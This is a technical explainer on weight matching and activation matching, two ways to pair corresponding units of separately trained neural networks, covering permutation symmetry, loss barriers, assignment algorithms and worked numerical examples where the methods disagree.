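# Weight matching and activation matching: two ways to decide which units of two neural networks correspond

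## Why must the units of two networks be matched before they can be compared?

An artificial neural network consists of layers of simple computing elements called units, joined by adjustable numbers called weights. Training gradually changes the weights until the network performs its task, such as naming the object in a photograph. Training the same network twice from different random starting points usually produces two networks of about equal accuracy whose weights look unrelated. Part of the difference is only in how the units are numbered. Unit 17 of the first network may respond to much the same patterns as unit 240 of the second, because ordinary training does not tie a particular response to a particular position.

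Comparing unit 17 of one network with unit 17 of the other is meaningless until we know which units correspond. Two common methods for finding this out are weight matching, which chooses the pairing that makes the two networks' weights as close as possible, and activation matching, which pairs units that respond similarly to the same inputs.

### Reordering a layer

A hidden unit lies between a network's input and its output. It multiplies each number from the previous layer by an incoming weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum, often ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The function's output is the unit's activation on that input. The next layer multiplies this activation by the unit's outgoing weights. In the notation of *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and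 Montúfar, 2026), the incoming weights of unit $j$ are row $j$ of its layer's weight matrix $W$, and its outgoing weights are column $j$ of the next layer's matrix. In a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image, each channel is treated as a unit.

Suppose a layer has two ReLU units, two inputs, one output and no biases. Unit 1 has incoming weights 2 and −1 and outgoing weight 3. Unit 2 has incoming weights 1 and 1 and outgoing weight −1. On the input (1, 1), the activations are 1 and 2, and the output is 3×1 − 1×2 = 1. If the two units swap places and each keeps all its weights, the activations become 2 and 1, and the output is −1×2 + 3×1, which is still 1. The sum has the same two terms in a different order, so the output is unchanged on every other input too. If only the incoming weights were swapped, the output on (1, 1) would be 3×2 − 1×1 = 5.

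The general rule, as Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, give it, uses a permutation matrix $P$, a table of zeros with a single 1 in each row and each column. Multiplying by $P$ reorders a layer's units, and the weights change as follows:

$$W' = PW, \qquad b' = Pb, \qquad W'_{\text{next}} = W_{\text{next}}P^{\top}.$$

The nonlinear function $\sigma$ acts on each unit separately, so it makes no difference whether the reordering comes before it or after it, and $P^{\top}$ undoes $P$:

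$$W_{\text{next}}P^{\top}\sigma(PWx + Pb) = W_{\text{next}}P^{\top}P\,\sigma(Wx+b) = W_{\text{next}}\,\sigma(Wx+b).$$

Reordering the units in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, does not change the function a network computes. This property is called permutation symmetry. Each hidden layer can usually be reordered independently, but *REPAIR* (2022) notes that layers that add their outputs to one shared stream, as in the residual networks (ResNets) common in image recognition, must all use the same permutation, or the function changes.

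A layer of $n$ units can be ordered in $n!$ ways, and the counts for separate layers multiply. Ainsworth and colleagues put the total number of orderings at about $10^{3498}$ for a plain network with three layers of 512 units and at $10^{55109}$ for ResNet50, a standard image classifier. The observable universe has perhaps $10^{82}$ atoms. Which ordering a training run ends up with is a matter of chance, determined by its seed, the random number that fixes the initial weights and the order of the data. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, trace this to two properties of ordinary training. The usual random initialisation makes every ordering equally likely, and reordering the initial weights reorders the trained ones in the same way.

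Units need to be matched even when nobody plans to merge two networks. *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) looks in the weights of trained networks for traces of how the training data drifted over time. For networks trained on Fakeddit, a collection of social-media posts, the procedure represents each of 1,024 hidden units as a list of 2,822 numbers, made by joining the unit's incoming and outgoing weights end to end. It reorders every network's units to fit a shared average before comparing weights across seeds.

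### Copies and near-copies

Two networks are exactly functionally equivalent if they give the same output on every possible input, and approximately equivalent if they give nearly the same output on the inputs of interest. The matching problem looks quite different in the two cases.

Suppose first that network B is a shuffled copy of network A. The correct pairing is the one that undoes the shuffle, so an experimenter who did the shuffling can check the answer. Horioka, Chiba and Uranishi (2026), in *Progressive Permutation Alignment with Temperature-Controlled Spectral Sharpening*, ran this test on the image classifiers VGG11 and ResNet18, with five random shuffles. Weight matching, which takes little compute, put every unit back in its place, while a competing gradient-based method left up to about 0.7% of the units misplaced.

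Two networks can compute exactly the same function even if one is not a reordered copy of the other. In a ReLU network, for example, doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged. Grillo and Montúfar prove that every ReLU architecture with at least two inputs and at least two units per hidden layer has a whole region of weight settings where reordering and rescaling units are the only ways to change the weights without changing the function. They also construct regions where other changes preserve the function, even though no unit could be removed. Researchers mostly ignore rescaling for networks trained in the ordinary way, because training tends to produce balanced weights.

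Now suppose that A and B come from different seeds. Bürgin and colleagues report that a layer often ends up with essentially the same features in each run, but in a different order, and that the paired units have only *approximately* the same function. No permutation then turns one network exactly into the other. Horioka and colleagues met this difficulty with neural radiance fields, networks whose weights encode a three-dimensional scene. Weight matching again recovered every unit on shuffled copies. For networks trained from different initial weights, they had no true permutation to check against, so they judged a pairing by the images that the averaged network rendered. Weight matching raised image quality from 6.2 decibels without matching to 11.1, but their own method reached 14.4. Weight matching had evidently missed a better pairing, at least for averaging.

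A test with three networks shows the same difficulty without any averaging. If each unit had one true counterpart in every other network, then following the pairings from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A would lead back to the same unit. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, applied weight matching to each of the three pairs separately and followed the loop, but the units did not return to their starting positions. Each network's reordered weights were at a distance of about 41 from the originals, where a consistent set of pairings would give zero. Some of this distance may arise because the algorithm only approximates the closest fit between weights. Crisostomi's alternative method gives zero because it forces the pairings to be consistent, which is useful for merging several networks but does not prove that the pairings are true.

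Whether two units are approximately the same depends on what one measures. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph nearly always have similar brightness, so a unit that reads one pixel and a unit that reads the pixel next to it will respond almost identically to photographs. Yet their incoming weights have nothing in common, and they would respond differently to an image of random dots. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (Sharma, Kwok and colleagues, 2024) defines alignment as a search for the permutation $P$ that maximises $\mathrm{sim}(A, P[B])$, where $P[B]$ is network B after reordering and the researcher chooses the similarity function "sim".

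### Loss barriers and the 2021 conjecture

Much of the interest in matching comes from attempts to average two networks' weights, which can go wrong if their units are not matched first. In the two-unit example, averaging the original network with its swapped copy gives two identical units, each with incoming weights 1.5 and 0 and outgoing weight 1. The second input no longer has any effect, and the output on (1, 1) is 3, although both networks gave 1.

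The loss barrier puts a number on such damage. Let $L(\theta)$ be the loss, or measure of error, of a network with weights $\theta$, and let $\alpha$ run from 0 to 1 along the straight line between two networks. Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, define the barrier as

$$B(\theta_1,\theta_2) = \sup_{\alpha}\Big[L(\alpha\theta_1 + (1-\alpha)\theta_2) - \big(\alpha L(\theta_1) + (1-\alpha)L(\theta_2)\big)\Big].$$

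The barrier is the largest amount by which the loss on the line exceeds the linear interpolation between the losses at its ends. (Some later papers subtract the average of the two end losses instead, which gives the same result when the two are equal.) If the task in the example is to output 1 on the input (1, 1), and the loss is the squared error, both ends have loss 0 and the midpoint has loss (3 − 1)² = 4. The loss is highest at the midpoint, so the barrier is 4. Undoing the swap removes the barrier. Two trained networks with a barrier of about zero have linear mode connectivity.

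Entezari and colleagues conjectured that differences in how units are numbered cause nearly all the barriers between networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard procedure that adjusts weights on small random batches of data. They hypothesised that, if the networks are wide enough, most of them belong to a set in which units can be reordered so that no barrier remains between any two networks. They called the conjecture bold, and they had little direct evidence for it. Their proof covered only networks with one hidden layer at random initialisation, before any training. A random search for good permutations removed the barrier for some small networks trained on handwritten digits but failed on deep image classifiers. Most of their evidence was indirect. Using more than 3,000 trained networks, they compared barriers between separately trained networks with barriers between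 random shufflings of a single network, and the two rose and fell together as width and depth changed. This would be expected if separately trained networks were shuffled near-copies of one another, but it does not reveal which permutations would match their units.

Ainsworth and colleagues found such permutations a year later, including the first to remove the barrier between two independently trained ResNets, on the small-image dataset CIFAR-10. They also constructed a pair of solutions that no permutation connects. SGD would not find these solutions, so they do not refute the conjecture, but they show that it concerns training and cannot follow from architecture alone. The barrier that remains after permutation also depends heavily on width. Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, point out that the 2022 result needed networks 16 to 32 times wider than the standard ones. In their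 own experiments with a small ResNet at standard and double width, the barriers stayed large after weight matching. For two-layer ReLU networks, *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity* finds a double descent, in which the remaining barrier falls, rises and falls again as width grows.

Sharma and colleagues add that the conjecture is often misquoted. Most experiments look for a permutation that suits one pair of networks, and a different pair may need a different one. With a mild extra assumption, the original statement implies the much stronger claim that a single reordering of each network suits all the others at once. They found little evidence for this in standard networks, apart from their own result that barriers among three aligned networks shrink with width. The conjecture concerns the loss of averaged networks and does not address whether a vanishing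 barrier also identifies the correct partner of each unit.

### Finding the best pairing

Once a researcher has chosen a measure of similarity, a table can hold the score of every possible pair. For two units in each network it might look like this:

| | Unit B1 | Unit B2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Unit A1** | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| **Unit A2** | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Units A1 and A2 of one network can be paired one-to-one with units B1 and B2 of another in two ways. Pairing A1 with B1 and A2 with B2 scores 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0, while pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 scores 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5. The second pairing has the higher total, even though B1 is the closest match for A1. Finding the pairing with the highest total is called the linear assignment problem. A layer of 512 units has too many possible pairings to try them all, but the Hungarian algorithm, from the 1950s, finds an exact optimum in polynomial time, meaning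 that the work grows only as a fixed power of the number of units. *REPAIR*, for instance, runs it on a table of correlations between the units' activations. The algorithm works with scores from any source, and it pairs every unit with something, however low the score.

The same problem arises with sparse autoencoders, small networks that researchers use to look for interpretable patterns inside a larger model. A sparse autoencoder is trained to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each direction, together with its strength on each input, is a feature. A feature's encoder row contains the weights that determine when the feature is active, and its decoder direction is the vector it adds to the sum when active. These correspond to a hidden unit's incoming and outgoing weights, so features can also be put in any order, and two autoencoders trained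 from different seeds have no common numbering.

For both units and features, the algorithm can find the best pairing only after someone has filled in the table. A researcher can fill it in from the weights or from responses to a set of inputs, and there are sensible reasons for either choice. If the two tables lead to different pairings, it is unclear what it means to call two units the same.

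## What does each method count as similarity?

Ainsworth and colleagues defined both methods as finding the pairing of units that minimizes a squared distance. Activation matching uses the distance between the units' responses, while weight matching uses the distance between the networks' weights. Crisostomi gives the same formulas four years later.

### Activation matching

The idea behind activation matching is that two networks must learn similar features to do the same task, so units with the same job should respond to the same inputs. Suppose that a hidden layer has $d$ units in each network, and choose $n$ inputs. Run network A on all of them and record the activations in a table $Z_A$ with $d$ rows and $n$ columns, so that row $i$ holds the responses of unit $i$. Do the same for network B. A permutation $P$ reorders the rows of $Z_B$, and activation matching chooses the $P$ that brings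 them closest to the rows of $Z_A$:

$$\arg\min_{P}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\big\|Z_A[:,k]-P\,Z_B[:,k]\big\|^2=\arg\max_{P}\,\big\langle P,\;Z_AZ_B^{\top}\big\rangle.$$

The angle brackets mean multiplying the two matrices entry by entry and adding up the results. Expanding the square on the left side gives the squared size of A's activations, plus the squared size of B's activations, minus twice this product of the two. Reordering B's units changes neither size, so the ordering that gives the smallest distance also gives the largest product.

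The matrix $Z_AZ_B^{\top}$ contains the scores. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the activation of A's unit $i$ times the activation of B's unit $j$, summed over all inputs. If one unit's activations on three inputs are 2, 0 and 1, and the other's are 1, 0 and 3, their score is 2×1 + 0×0 + 1×3 = 5. Since $P$ has a single 1 in each row and column, it selects one score per unit, and maximising the sum of the selected scores is a linear assignment problem.

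Activation matching solves a separate assignment problem for each layer. Reordering the units of the previous layer, along with their weights, does not change any activation in the current one, so each layer can be matched without knowing how the others match. One pass over the training data supplies the activations for every layer. Tatro, Chen and colleagues (2020) describe the small adjustments that two common architectures need in *Optimizing Mode Connectivity via Neuron Alignment*. A convolutional channel gives a response at every position in the image, so they compare channels over all positions. In a residual network, where several layers must share one permutation, they average the score tables of those layers and solve a single assignment problem.

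### Weight matching

In a network's first hidden layer, each unit reads the input directly. If a unit in A and a unit in B have the same incoming weights and bias, they compute exactly the same thing, and if the weights are close, it is reasonable to pair them. Weight matching extends this reasoning to the whole network by choosing the permutations that minimise the squared distance between all of A's weights and all of B's. As before, minimising the distance is the same as maximising a product. For a network with weight matrices $W_1,\dots,W_L$, and so with $L-1$ hidden layers, the quantity to maximise is

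$$\big\langle W_1^{A},P_1W_1^{B}\big\rangle+\big\langle W_2^{A},P_2W_2^{B}P_1^{\top}\big\rangle+\dots+\big\langle W_L^{A},W_L^{B}P_{L-1}^{\top}\big\rangle.$$

Every term except the first and last contains two permutations. A weight in $W_2$ joins a unit in the first hidden layer to a unit in the second, so we can compare it with a weight in the other network only after we have matched the units at both ends. The best pairing in each layer therefore depends on the pairings in the layers next to it.

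Networks with one hidden layer don't have this difficulty. Their inputs and outputs have a fixed order, so $P_1$ is the only unknown and the Hungarian algorithm finds the exact optimum. The networks in *Latent States in Neural Networks* have one hidden layer, so a single list of incoming and outgoing weights per unit is enough.

Ainsworth and colleagues prove that weight matching is NP-hard for networks with two or more hidden layers, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Their proof starts from the quadratic assignment problem, an example of which is placing factories on sites so that the heaviest traffic travels the shortest distances. In that problem, one permutation reorders both the rows and the columns of a matrix, whereas weight matching allows a different permutation for each. The proof adds a large multiple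 of the identity matrix to one matrix and subtracts it from the other. Any solution with two different permutations then scores worse than every solution with equal ones, which reduces weight matching to the quadratic assignment problem. A fast exact algorithm for weight matching would therefore also solve a problem known to be NP-hard. The result concerns the worst case, and trained networks may be much easier to match.

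In practice Ainsworth and colleagues settle for an approximation called coordinate descent. It keeps the permutations of all layers but one fixed, finds the best permutation for the remaining layer, and moves on to another layer. For layer $\ell$ the score table is

$$\underbrace{W_\ell^{A}\,P_{\ell-1}\,(W_\ell^{B})^{\top}}_{\text{incoming weights}}+\underbrace{(W_{\ell+1}^{A})^{\top}P_{\ell+1}\,W_{\ell+1}^{B}}_{\text{outgoing weights}}.$$

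The incoming term is the dot product of the incoming weights of A's unit $i$ and B's unit $j$, with the units of B's previous layer arranged according to their current matching. The outgoing term is the same product for the outgoing weights and the next layer. When the order of the neighbouring layers is fixed, every entry in the table is known, so the Hungarian algorithm can find the matching with the highest total.

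Two tiny networks from the same paper illustrate the algorithm. Each has one input $x$, two hidden layers of two units, one output and no biases. I set the paper's small constant to 0.1 and take $x$ to be positive, so the ReLUs change nothing. In both networks, the two units of the first hidden layer multiply $x$ by 1 and by 1.1. In network A, unit 1 of the second hidden layer receives input from unit 1 of the first with weight 1, unit 2 receives input from unit 2 with weight 0.1, and the output uses only unit 1. In network B, unit 2 of the second hidden layer receives input from unit 2 of the first with weight 1, unit 1 receives no input, and the output uses only unit 2. Network A therefore outputs $x$ through the units numbered 1, and network B outputs $1.1x$ through the units numbered 2.

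Coordinate descent starts from the given order. In each sum below, the first number comes from the incoming weights and the second from the outgoing weights.

| Layer updated | Total if the order stays as given | Total if B's units swap | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 2.21 + 0.10 = 2.31 | 2.20 + 0 = 2.20 | as given |
| Second hidden layer | 0.10 + 0 = 0.10 | 0 + 1 = 1.00 | swap |
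| First hidden layer | 2.21 + 0 = 2.21 | 2.20 + 1 = 3.20 | swap |
| Second hidden layer | 0 + 0 = 0 | 1 + 1 = 2.00 | swap |

At first, the algorithm leaves the first hidden layer alone because the incoming weights, 1 and 1.1, already match perfectly. After it swaps the units in the second hidden layer, it swaps those in the first too, because the outgoing weights now show which unit carries the signal. Nothing changes after that, so the algorithm stops. The average of A and the reordered B outputs $1.05x$, halfway between the outputs of the two original networks.

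The algorithm always stops. Every change raises the total, so the algorithm can never return to an earlier set of permutations, and there are only finitely many sets. In tests by Ainsworth and colleagues, it took 3 seconds on a plain network with three layers of 512 units and 33 seconds on ResNet50. Given a shuffled copy of a network, it recovered the shuffle in three or four passes over the layers. For a pair of ResNet50 networks, the merged network's accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, was about 7% after only one pass, compared with 51% after the full algorithm.

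The algorithm can stop at a pairing that is not the best one. Horioka and colleagues point out that each update commits to a definite pairing, so a mistake in one layer can spread to its neighbours, and that the random order in which the algorithm visits layers can change the result. Their own method moves from input to output and makes its pairings definite only gradually. Crisostomi's algorithm instead updates all layers together. At each step it computes the same incoming and outgoing terms for every layer, solves the assignment problems, and moves only part of the way towards the solutions.

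Crisostomi also notes that matching A to B layer by layer may not give the inverse of matching B to A. The squared distance between the networks is the same in both directions, so if there is a single best pairing, an exact solver would find it in both cases. When the two directions disagree, the cause is usually the layer-by-layer approximation rather than the definition of similarity.

### Variants of activation matching

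Many papers replace the product of activations with their correlation. For each unit, subtract its mean activation $\mu$ over the inputs and divide by its standard deviation $s$ before multiplying:

$$\mathrm{corr}(i,j)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{Z_A[i,k]-\mu_i^{A}}{s_i^{A}}\cdot\frac{Z_B[j,k]-\mu_j^{B}}{s_j^{B}}.$$

Suppose one unit responds to three inputs with 1, 2 and 3, and another responds with 12, 14 and 16. Their correlation is 1, although the squared distance between them is large. Tatro and colleagues argue that correlation is the right measure because the next layer can compensate for differences in scale and offset by adjusting its weights and biases. If every unit had mean 0 and standard deviation 1, correlation and squared distance would choose the same pairing.

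Activation matching can compare units' responses before or after the nonlinear function. Suppose that on some input one ReLU unit has a weighted sum of −5 and another has −0.1. The sums differ by 4.9, but the ReLU turns both into zero, so the next layer receives the same value from each unit. Comparing responses before the ReLU therefore counts differences that don't affect the output on the inputs used, though they may show how the units would behave on other inputs.

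Tatro and colleagues compared these variants on a narrow ten-layer convolutional network and three image datasets. After each kind of matching, they trained a curved path of low loss between the two networks and measured accuracy along it. Every variant was better than no matching. Correlation clearly beat squared distance, and activations taken after the nonlinearity beat those taken before it. They also proved an upper limit on the loss, which matching tightens, but the proof applies directly only to squared distance before the nonlinearity. It requires a layer's values to split into a part from each network, which they no longer do after the nonlinearity. The case for correlation therefore rests on the experiment and the argument about the next layer.

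Ainsworth and colleagues, however, found that correlation worked as well as squared distance. They kept squared distance because they thought it more principled and easier to implement. Both findings can be true, since Ainsworth and colleagues used other networks and averaged weights along straight lines, but the findings do not support a general ranking of the two measures.

Kutomanov (2026), in *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks*, ignores how strongly a ReLU unit responds and records only whether it is active on each input. The distance between two units is the number of inputs that activate exactly one of them, divided by the number that activate at least one. If unit A1 is active on inputs 1, 2 and 3, and unit B1 on inputs 2, 3 and 4, the distance is 2/4.

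### Variants of weight matching

The main choice here is which weights to include. Singh and Jaggi (2019), in *Model Fusion via Optimal Transport*, define two distances between units. Their activation-based distance is the ordinary Euclidean distance between the units' responses to a sample of inputs, before the nonlinearity. Their weight-based distance is the Euclidean distance between the units' incoming weights and leaves out the outgoing ones. (Their method also allows a unit to have several partial partners.)

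Incoming weights can be compared only if the previous layer's units are in the same order in both networks. Singh and Jaggi therefore start at the input, whose order is fixed, and match the first hidden layer. They then reorder the next layer's incoming weights to fit that match, and continue to the output in a single pass. They call this procedure greedy and say that a joint search over all layers would be intractable for deep networks.

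A single pass gives the wrong matching for the pair of tiny networks. The incoming weights of the first hidden layer match perfectly in the given order, so the pass keeps that order and pairs the unit that carries A's signal with one that B does not use. It also keeps the second hidden layer in the given order, and the average of the two networks outputs about $0.55x$. Ainsworth and colleagues built the example to show what outgoing weights add.

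Incoming weights can be enough when the two networks differ very little. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2026) follows the units of one network along a Markov chain, a long series of plausible weight settings, each a modification of the last. It matches each setting to the previous one using only the incoming weights of the first layer, then multiplies the permutations to track how the units have changed places since the start. The procedure is stable if the steps are small, but networks from different seeds do not meet this condition.

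Xu, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Training-Free Pretrained Model Merging*, use incoming and outgoing weights and then add activations, because they found units with very similar weights whose activations were entirely different. If $C_W$ is the score table from weights and $C_Z$ the score table from activations, they match on

$$\alpha\,C_W+(1-\alpha)\,C_Z,$$

where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. The total score of a pairing is a sum of table entries, so mixing the tables is the same as mixing the two objectives. The combination also helps with a circular problem in weight matching, where each layer's scores are reliable only after its neighbours have been matched. Xu and colleagues match every layer by activations first, which needs no knowledge of the neighbours, and bring in the weights afterwards. The researcher still has to choose $\alpha$, and with it how much each kind of similarity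 counts.

### The effect of rescaling a unit

Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number $c$ and its outgoing weights by $1/c$ makes its activations $c$ times as large without changing the network's function. A good measure of whether two units do the same thing should arguably not depend on this rescaling, but the squared distance between their weights or activations does.

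Let network A have one hidden layer with two ReLU units. Unit A1 has incoming weights 1 and 0 and outgoing weight 1. Unit A2 has incoming weights 2 and 1 and outgoing weight −1. Network B is a copy of A with its first unit rescaled by $c=10$, so B1 has incoming weights 10 and 0 and outgoing weight 0.1. The correct pairing is A1 with B1 and A2 with B2. The activations come from the three inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1).

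| Score | Correct pairing | Swapped pairing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of all weights | 10.1 + 6 = 16.1 | 1 + 19.9 = 20.9 | swapped |
| Product of activations | 20 + 14 = 34 | 5 + 50 = 55 | swapped |
| Correlation of activations | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.87 + 0.87 = 1.73 | correct |

The large numbers in B1 give it a high score with A2, whose weights and activations are larger than those of A1. Both versions of squared distance therefore give the wrong pairing for two networks that compute the same function, while correlation gives the right one. In this example, the product of activations fails when $c$ exceeds 3, and the product of weights fails when $c$ exceeds about 5.4. Since training tends to balance the weights, differences this large may be rare between two networks trained with the same settings. Weight matching also has a simple remedy. Before matching, Kutomanov divides each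 unit's incoming weights by their overall length and multiplies the next layer's weights to compensate, which would make B1 identical to A1 again.

Rescaling is one of several changes that affect the measures differently. The table below shows which changes in or around network B alter the score of a pair of units. The first two preserve the network's function. Changing only the outgoing weights usually alters the function, and the change in the last row leaves the network itself as it is.

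| Change | Incoming weights, squared distance | All weights, squared distance | Activations, squared distance | Activations, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder the previous layer, with its weights | changes | changes | same | same |
| Multiply a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by $c$ and its outgoing weights by $1/c$ | changes | changes | changes | same |
| Alter only the unit's outgoing weights | same | changes | same | same |
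| Use a different set of inputs | same | same | changes | changes |

### What each method takes for granted

Weight matching treats every weight as equally important. In images of handwritten digits, for example, the corner pixels are nearly always blank. A weight on a pixel that is blank in every training image has no effect on the unit's response, and training leaves it at its random starting value unless the procedure shrinks all weights. Yet a difference of 0.1 in this weight adds as much to the squared distance as the same difference in a weight on a central pixel. Ainsworth and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring the data is a handicap, but accept it because it makes the method faster.

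Weight matching also requires the two networks to have the same architecture, since otherwise there is no corresponding weight to subtract. Activation matching does not, because one can compare any two units' responses to the same inputs. But weight matching works when the training data are private or lost, an advantage that Singh and Jaggi stress.

Activation matching depends on the choice of inputs, but the number of inputs seems to matter little. Tatro and colleagues obtained the same permutation from 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 images for networks trained on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes. Singh and Jaggi typically used between 100 and 400. These samples all came from the usual data, so they do not show how other kinds of images would affect the matching.

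The activation matching score is a sum over inputs, so common inputs dominate it. If two units both respond to vertical edges and one also responds to stop signs, but only one photograph in a thousand contains a stop sign, the units will look nearly identical unless the response to stop signs is very strong. A researcher who cares about stop signs can include more of them, and Singh and Jaggi suggest choosing inputs to favour particular classes when merging networks. The pairing then describes how the units behave on the chosen inputs, and different inputs may give a different pairing.

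Activation matching also ignores how later layers use a unit's output. Two units with identical responses have the highest possible correlation even if the next layer adds one and subtracts the other. In the pair of tiny networks, the first hidden layers of A and B respond identically in the given order, so activation matching by squared distance keeps that order, although A uses only unit 1 and B uses only unit 2. In the second hidden layer it swaps the units, as weight matching does. The average of the two networks outputs $1.05x$, as it did after weight matching, even though the two methods pair every unit in the first hidden layer differently.

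## When must the two methods agree, and when can they differ?

In the pair of tiny networks, the two methods disagree because weight matching uses outgoing weights and activation matching ignores them. The methods can also disagree when all the outgoing weights are equal, depending on the inputs that the layer receives.

### From weights to responses

Take one unit from each network, with incoming weights $a$ and $b$, and give both the same input $x$. Their responses before the nonlinear function, called pre-activations, are $a^\top x$ and $b^\top x$ (leaving out biases), so they differ by $(a-b)^\top x$. Squaring this difference and averaging over the inputs gives

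$$\mathbb{E}\big[(a^\top x-b^\top x)^2\big]=(a-b)^\top\,\mathbb{E}[xx^\top]\,(a-b)=(a-b)^\top C\,(a-b).$$

The entry of $C$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is the mean of the product $x_i x_j$ of two inputs, so $C$ is the second-moment matrix of the inputs. If every input has mean zero, the diagonal entries of $C$ are variances and the other entries are covariances.

If $C$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, $C=cI$, the formula reduces to $c\,\|a-b\|^2$, so every activation distance is $c$ times the corresponding distance between incoming weights. Multiplying all the distances by the same positive number does not change which pairing is best, so the two methods must agree. For any other $C$, activation matching counts weight differences more in directions where the inputs are large, while weight matching treats all directions alike.

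In a network's first layer, matching incoming weights amounts to matching activations on random noise. If two units each read one pixel, with weight 1, and the two pixels are neighbours, the squared distance between their weights is 2 for any images. When the pixels have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.95, the mean squared difference between the units' responses is only 2 − 2×0.95 = 0.1. On random noise with the same mean and variance, the correlation is 0, so the mean squared difference is 2, which equals the squared distance between the weights.

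In *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport*, Ferbach, Goujaud and colleagues (2024) turned this link into a method. They match incoming weights layer by layer but measure distance with $C$, which they estimate from the activations that feed the layer in network A. They tested it on networks with three hidden layers of 512 units, trained on handwritten digits at learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.1. Averaging the networks worked consistently and substantially better after this matching than after plain weight matching. This suggests that ignoring $C$ makes weight matching worse, at least in these small networks.

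The formula assumes that both units receive the same input. This is true in the first hidden layer, but later layers read the activations of earlier ones, which correspond only roughly. If the previous layer supplies $x$ in network A and $x'$ in the reordered network B, the responses differ by

$$(a-b)^\top x+b^\top(x-x').$$

Comparing the incoming weights leaves out the second term. To relate activation matching to weights, Ito, Yamada and Kumagai (2024), in *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching*, therefore assume that the previous layer's outputs are already close. They argue that under this assumption the two methods work on the same principle, since both mainly align the directions that the weights amplify most. A ReLU weakens the link a little further because it can shrink the difference between two responses but never enlarge it, so the formula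 gives only an upper limit on the distance after the ReLU.

In hidden layers, $C$ is far from a multiple of the identity even if the inputs are uncorrelated, because ReLU activations are never negative and so their means are not zero. Take 512 independent inputs, each the ReLU of a standard normal number. Each has mean 0.40 and variance 0.34. The mean square of the input along the direction in which all 512 rise together is about 240 times that along any direction perpendicular to it. Activation matching by squared distance therefore pays great attention to whether two units' incoming weights have the same sum. Correlation removes this effect, since it subtracts the means and so replaces $C$ with the covariance matrix $\Sigma$:

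$$\mathrm{corr}(a^\top x,\,b^\top x)=\frac{a^\top\Sigma\, b}{\sqrt{a^\top\Sigma\, a}\,\sqrt{b^\top\Sigma\, b}}.$$

If $\Sigma$ is a multiple of the identity, this is the cosine of the angle between the two units' incoming weights.

The methods can also agree when $C$ is uneven, provided that one pairing is clearly the best. Let $\lambda_{\max}$ and $\lambda_{\min}$ be the largest and smallest mean squares of the input along any direction (the extreme eigenvalues of $C$). The activation cost of a pairing always lies between $\lambda_{\min}$ and $\lambda_{\max}$ times its weight cost. Suppose that the best pairing by incoming weights costs $D_1$ and every other pairing costs at least $D_2$. In activations, the first then costs at most $\lambda_{\max}D_1$ and the others at least $\lambda_{\min}D_2$. The methods must therefore agree whenever

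$$\frac{D_2}{D_1}>\frac{\lambda_{\max}}{\lambda_{\min}}.$$

When one network is a shuffled copy of the other, the correct pairing makes $D_1$ zero. Both methods then recover the shuffle, unless two units are identical or the inputs don't span the whole input space. For networks trained from different seeds, no pairing has zero cost, so the two methods can choose different pairings, depending on the shape of $C$.

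### Two networks that the methods pair differently

Let networks A and B each have two inputs, one hidden layer of two units, one output and no biases. All outgoing weights are 1, so they add nothing to the distance between the networks. The incoming weights are:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Network A** | (1, 2) | (−0.5, −2) |
| **Network B** | (1, −2) | (−0.5, 2) |

The two inputs are uncorrelated and have mean 0. The first has variance 1 and the second has variance 0.01. The activation cost of matching two units is the squared difference between their weights on each input, multiplied by that input's variance and summed over both inputs.

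| Pairing | Cost in weights | Cost in pre-activations |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the order (A1–B1, A2–B2) | 16 + 16 = 32 | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 |
| Swap B's units (A1–B2, A2–B1) | 2.25 + 2.25 = 4.5 | 2.25 + 2.25 = 4.5 |

Weight matching swaps the units, while activation matching keeps their order. A1 and B1 have opposite weights on the second input, which makes their weight vectors very different, but that input hardly varies. Their weights on the first input, which varies a lot, are identical.

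The two methods disagree whether activations are compared by squared distance or by correlation. The correlations sum to 1.65 if the units keep their order and to −1.68 if they swap. The disagreement does not depend on the nonlinearity either. If the units are ReLUs and the inputs are normally distributed, the costs after the ReLU are about 0.14 for keeping the order and 1.31 for swapping. However, because the weight costs differ by a factor of 32/4.5, or about 7.1, activation matching would also swap the units if the first input's variance were less than 7.1 times the second's.

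Suppose first that the units are linear, meaning that each outputs its weighted sum unchanged. Network A then computes $(x_1+2x_2)+(-0.5x_1-2x_2)=0.5x_1$, and network B computes the same function. The two methods pair every unit differently, but averaging the weights under either pairing gives a network that also computes $0.5x_1$.

With ReLU units, the pairing can change the average network's output. On the input (−2, 0), networks A and B both output 1. If B's units keep their order, the average network's units have weights (1, 0) and (−0.5, 0), and it also outputs 1. If B's units are swapped, the averaged weights are (0.25, 2) and (0.25, −2). Both weighted sums are then −0.5, so both ReLUs return 0 and the network outputs 0. On (2, 0), A, B and the unswapped average all output 2, while the swapped average outputs 1.

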